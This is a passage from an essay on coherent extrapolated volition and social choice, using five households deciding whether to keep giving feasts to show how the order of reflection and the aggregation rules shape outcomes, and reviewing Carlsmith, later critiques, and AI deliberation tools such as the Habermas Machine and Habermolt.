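The same is true of every household. Even A, which refuses no matter what, might enjoy going to its neighbours' feasts and be sorry if they stopped. So with the same thresholds, all five households could prefer that everyone refuse, or that only A refuse. A designer who predicted every response perfectly would still need to find out what people cared about.

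If everybody prefers the same resting point, they can in principle agree to move there together, as Swedish drivers did. If preferences differ, the designer needs a rule for combining them, and the result can again depend on order. With three resting points, one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X. If people then vote on two at a time and the loser drops out, whoever sets the sequence of votes can make any of the three win.

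Despite that problem, asking people about resting points seems the best of the five procedures when preferences are available. It is the only one that can reveal that everyone is stuck with an outcome nobody wants.

### Results that turn on who moved first

Suppose A happened to reflect first and all five households now refuse. We can test whether this refusal expresses what they want by changing only the order of reflection and holding their final response rules and preferences fixed. If the result changes, what they want does not explain why they got one outcome rather than the other.

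This test may seem too strict, because people can want what they came to by chance, such as the town they grew up in or the partner they met. But someone who loves her town would normally refuse to exchange it for another, whereas a resting point can persist even if everyone in it would gladly exchange it, because nobody can make the exchange alone. It is therefore more useful to ask whether people would swap the outcome for the alternative if they could all do so together. If they all would, the outcome does not express what they want. If nobody minds which outcome they get, as with which side of the road to drive on, letting order decide does no harm. If they disagree, the order of reflection settles the matter much as a coin toss would, which can be fair but doesn't reveal a shared wish.

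Reflection leaves C, D and E unmoved, but these households still have a great deal of influence over the village's future through their thresholds, so A and B don't decide it alone. If D's threshold had been 1 instead of 3, all five would have refused in every order. If C's had been 4 instead of 2, A would have ended up alone in every order.

But people with influence don't always get what they want. Suppose C, D and E all value the feasts and hate to stand out. If A reflects early, these three households end up with an outcome they like less, even though they never changed their minds. If they all want the feasts to end, they lose out when B reflects first. Slowing down the early movers would therefore help people whose views don't change in some villages and hurt them in others. Giving their preferences between the resting points the same weight as everyone else's would protect them more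 reliably.

### How much power the designer has

Yudkowsky measures a programmer's influence in bits, and says that three attempts at an acceptable result amount to 1.6 bits. Choosing between two outcomes is one bit of influence, and choosing among four is two bits. A designer who may pick any of the 120 orders for the five households has only one bit of influence, because the orders lead to only two outcomes. Choosing the order gives the designer no influence in a group where every order leads to the same outcome, but it could give a lot in a large society with many resting points.

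Yudkowsky's rule for programmers is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A designer who compared the results of several orders and then picked one would be steering. Committing to an order before anyone knows where it leads would prevent this, and so would a lottery. But a lottery wouldn't give the decision to the villagers, and somebody would still have to choose the odds. Revising everyone at once would still allow steering, because a designer who knew the thresholds would know that it leaves A alone.

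Yudkowsky allows a limited search. If people's extrapolated wishes fail to cohere, the process may try one different "order of evaluation", and if that fails too, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. He means the order in which the process answers its own questions, not the order in which people reflect. Searching over the order in which people reflect would be risky. If B reflects first, the village splits one against four, so a process looking for agreement might try A first, find that all five refuse, and stop. It would treat their matching behaviour as matching wishes, even if four of the five would rather have kept the feasts. Yudkowsky wants to guard against forced agreement by limiting the search to a few options and having a Last Judge check the answer. Running every order to find what they all share is safer, because the designer can't pick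 a favourite.

### Which social forces to include

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the social forces "contributing to niceness", but not necessarily the rest. In the village, this selection could decide the outcome.

If the procedure treats B's concern for its neighbours' goodwill as conformity and leaves it out, B's threshold stays at 1. The final thresholds are then 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all five households refuse in every order. If the procedure keeps B's caution as consideration for others but leaves out A's new unwillingness to pretend, treating it as vanity, A's threshold stays at 1 and no household refuses in any order. Either choice removes the order dependence. Both motives are mixed, and the designer can't use information about the households to determine which part of each is nice.

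The obvious objection is that sorting good influences from bad already requires values. Yudkowsky accepts that the process has to start somewhere, but replies that the programmers need only a satisfactory first version, which can then work out what version people would prefer and replace itself with that. If someone proposed extrapolating compassion but not hatred, he would reply that the judgement that compassion is better itself came from a human mind. The process should therefore extrapolate that judgement along with everything else, and the programmers need not build it in.

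This is a good reply to the charge that the programmers' values would rule forever, but a less convincing one to order dependence. Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory starting versions might lead to different final versions, each best by its own standard. A process that began by discounting B's caution might approve of having done so, and so might one that began by discounting A's honesty. The procedure itself could then have two resting points, just as a village can. Yudkowsky accepts this as long as people end up in "a Nice Place to Live". He is right that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also change the course of history, but the bird, unlike the programmers, doesn't know what the alternatives are.

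### Combining wishes before or after extrapolating them

A designer also has to decide whether to combine people's wishes before or after extrapolating them. The forum post *CEV* suggests finding humanity's coherent volition first and then extrapolating it. It imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. We could hardly guess from their ideologies which of them is polite or kind in daily life. We could better guess how they vote, and better still how they would redesign the universe, where each one's paradise would be hell for the others. If extrapolation moves people from everyday concerns towards such ideals, agreement becomes harder the further it goes.

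Averaging people's ratings before they reflect can give a different result from averaging them afterwards, even in a simple case. Suppose three households rate the feast at 2, 6 and 6, where 0 means ending it and 10 means keeping it, and that reflection strengthens each household's initial view, moving ratings below 5 to 0 and ratings above 5 to 10. If we average first, we get about 4.7, which reflection moves to 0, so the feast ends. If the households reflect first, their ratings become 0, 10 and 10, which average about 6.7, so the feast continues. The two orders are sure to agree when reflection changes everyone's rating by the same linear rule, such as moving it halfway towards 3, but asymmetric reflection generally doesn't meet that condition.

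Combining people's wills before reflection makes the order of individual reflection irrelevant, since only the combined will reflects. But that will belongs to nobody, so it's unclear how it should reflect. If Anna reflects conservatively and Ben open-mindedly, the designer must invent a way for their combined will to reflect. Combining first also builds in people's current mistakes, so in a village with pluralistic ignorance, the combined will might start out favouring a feast that nobody likes.

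One commenter on the post says that people seem alike in daily life because social reality constrains their behaviour, and that this may not make their values any more alike. Another doubts that extrapolation would bring out grand ideals much, because the AI would examine how people would respond to particular situations they actually lived through. A third argues that people who disagree can still compromise, and that since cooperation has increased through history, agreement will be easier to reach if extrapolation comes first. The reply was that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends. That seems right, but people who knew more might well notice that compromise serves them better than conflict.

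One long reply proposes that an AI should act for a group only on what the group's current and extrapolated wishes have in common. Under this rule, each of the five households would refuse only when both its present and its reflective self would. The thresholds become 1, 3, 2, 3 and 4, and nobody refuses. Even A, whose support survives every order, would go on giving feasts. The rule protects people from bad extrapolations by giving their unreflective selves a veto, but that veto can also block good ones.

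Another proposal is to extrapolate each community separately, but this might make the separation permanent before anyone knew whether it was wise. Yudkowsky opposes starting with a separate wish for every individual for a similar reason. A collective process could later give individuals control over their own affairs, but individuals with separate wishes would have no way to redesign the rules for how those wishes interact. He would therefore start with the collective process, because people can leave it later. The principle is attractive, but it only helps in choosing where to start, and the minority in a collective process may find it harder to leave than he supposes.

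Whether to combine people's views before or after extrapolating them depends largely on why people disagree. Extrapolating first will shrink disagreements if most come from ignorance, but worsen them if most come from ideals that harden with thought. The deliberative polls offer slight support for extrapolating first, since extreme answers tended to soften, but a weekend of discussion in Dallas is weak evidence about the effects of far longer reflection on much larger questions.

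### Someone has to choose

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that no fact about a person determines the right way to idealize them. He considers three possible sources for a standard and finds a problem with each.

- **Full information.** A being that knew everything relevant might be so unlike the original person that it is hard to see why its wishes should count. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants a world that his present self cannot understand. Two such beings might also want different things because they had read the same books in a different order.
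- **The person's actual views about how to reflect.** These may conflict with one another or be mistaken. It also isn't obvious why someone's wishes about methods should overrule their wishes about everything else.
- **The person's idealized views about how to reflect.** This is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Requiring a process to win the approval of those who have been through it doesn't help much, because successful brainwashing would pass.

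Carlsmith thinks idealization can still be useful. Different procedures may converge, and even if they don't, they may agree on a good deal. For example, he doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks. Keeping what all procedures agree on is the same idea as keeping what all orders share. Where the procedures disagree, he thinks a person should treat their possible idealized selves as advisers and decide for themselves which to trust.

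The argument is hard to rebut, and it weakens Yudkowsky's reply that the starting procedure can revise itself, since a procedure can easily approve its own results. But Carlsmith's conclusion applies better to one person than to a village. Grace is shaping her own life when she decides which of her possible selves to trust, whereas a designer who chooses between revising everyone at once and asking about resting points is shaping other people's lives. Asking the villagers which procedure they prefer is an improvement, but if they disagree, somebody must again decide how to combine their answers.

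A more recent objection is that there may be nothing to extrapolate until people have dealt with one another. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that interaction shapes what people want, so a system that tries to satisfy people's wants may be changing them. They cite evidence that YouTube users move from milder to more extreme content over time. They also argue that an AI able to predict every response to its actions would still lack legitimacy unless people could contest its decisions, contribute what they privately know and demand reasons.

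The five households show how prediction can become a form of control. If an AI announces that all five will refuse the feast, and everyone believes it, each household expects the other four to refuse, and so refuses too. If it announces that only A will refuse, that also comes true. Since both forecasts would be accurate, the AI cannot use accuracy to choose between them. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society chooses among such outcomes, and they think the affected people must take part in it.

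This objection is strong against any procedure that extrapolates people in isolation, but weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal, which extrapolates them together. The examples are also mostly of systems that pursue narrow goals, such as engagement or profit, and a procedure designed to help people reflect might influence them in better ways. Part of the objection still stands, because a villager who argues with her neighbours has the chance to object along the way, and one whose simulated self does the arguing does not, even if both would reach the same view.

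Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) go further in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They reject the search for a hidden objective that "everyone's better self would endorse". They think societies hold together despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because they have ways of resolving conflict. On this view, the village might not need to agree about the feast. It could agree that families who refuse to give one will still get help at the harvest. If that kept B from becoming more cautious, all five would refuse whatever the order, and a family that still wanted to give feasts would be free to do so.

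### The Habermas Machine

Researchers have already built a system that takes everyone's views privately and simultaneously. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. It helped groups of up to five people find common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it worked:

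1. Each participant privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. Participants ranked the drafts they saw, then wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine used the criticisms to write new drafts, participants ranked those, and finally they chose between the original winner and the revised one.

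The whole exercise took about 15 minutes per question. Participants never spoke to each other, so nobody could gain the advantage that early speakers have in an ordinary discussion.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents took part in 2023, but Tessler and colleagues say the team trained the machine on a convenience sample of 2,110 people and repeated the results with a representative one. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more than their proportional share.

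The five households would benefit most from being able to answer in their own words. E could then explain that it would love to stop giving feasts if everyone else did, whereas in a yes-or-no vote it could only say that it will keep giving them. If several households wrote the same thing, the machine might propose that they all stop on the same day, a kind of solution that can't be found from thresholds alone.

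Some effects of order remain in this design. The machine uses the first winner to write its revised statements, so a different first winner could lead to a different result. For larger groups, the way people are divided could matter too. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and then among the clusters. If a simple majority decided at each level, as few as 216 people could prevail by casting six of the ten votes at six tables in each of six clusters. The machine is designed to find broad agreement rather than a bare majority, which should reduce the problem, but whoever assigns people to tables might still affect the outcome.

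Critics have also questioned the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, and Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of voting rule and training data already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Both arguments fit the example of the five households, where a search for agreement can settle on whichever outcome has everyone behaving alike.

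*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system without simultaneous rounds, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can join a discussion at any time, and it ranks the proposed statements. When someone adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders. In practice, each agent had ranked the statements in a given discussion only once. A late statement would therefore lose to an earlier one that most of those agents had placed in their top half, even if their users would have preferred the late one, unless enough new agents arrived to outvote them.

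The agents' opinions were also suspiciously similar. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Opinions based on an interview about the specific topic varied more, though there were only 33. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 users with agents on the site had ever revised an opinion.

Low and colleagues consider it an open question whether deliberation by agents can change the people they represent. Their site currently has no way to distinguish users who edit an opinion to correct the agent's mistake from users who edit it because they have changed their minds. For a group like the five households, whether order matters can depend on this difference.
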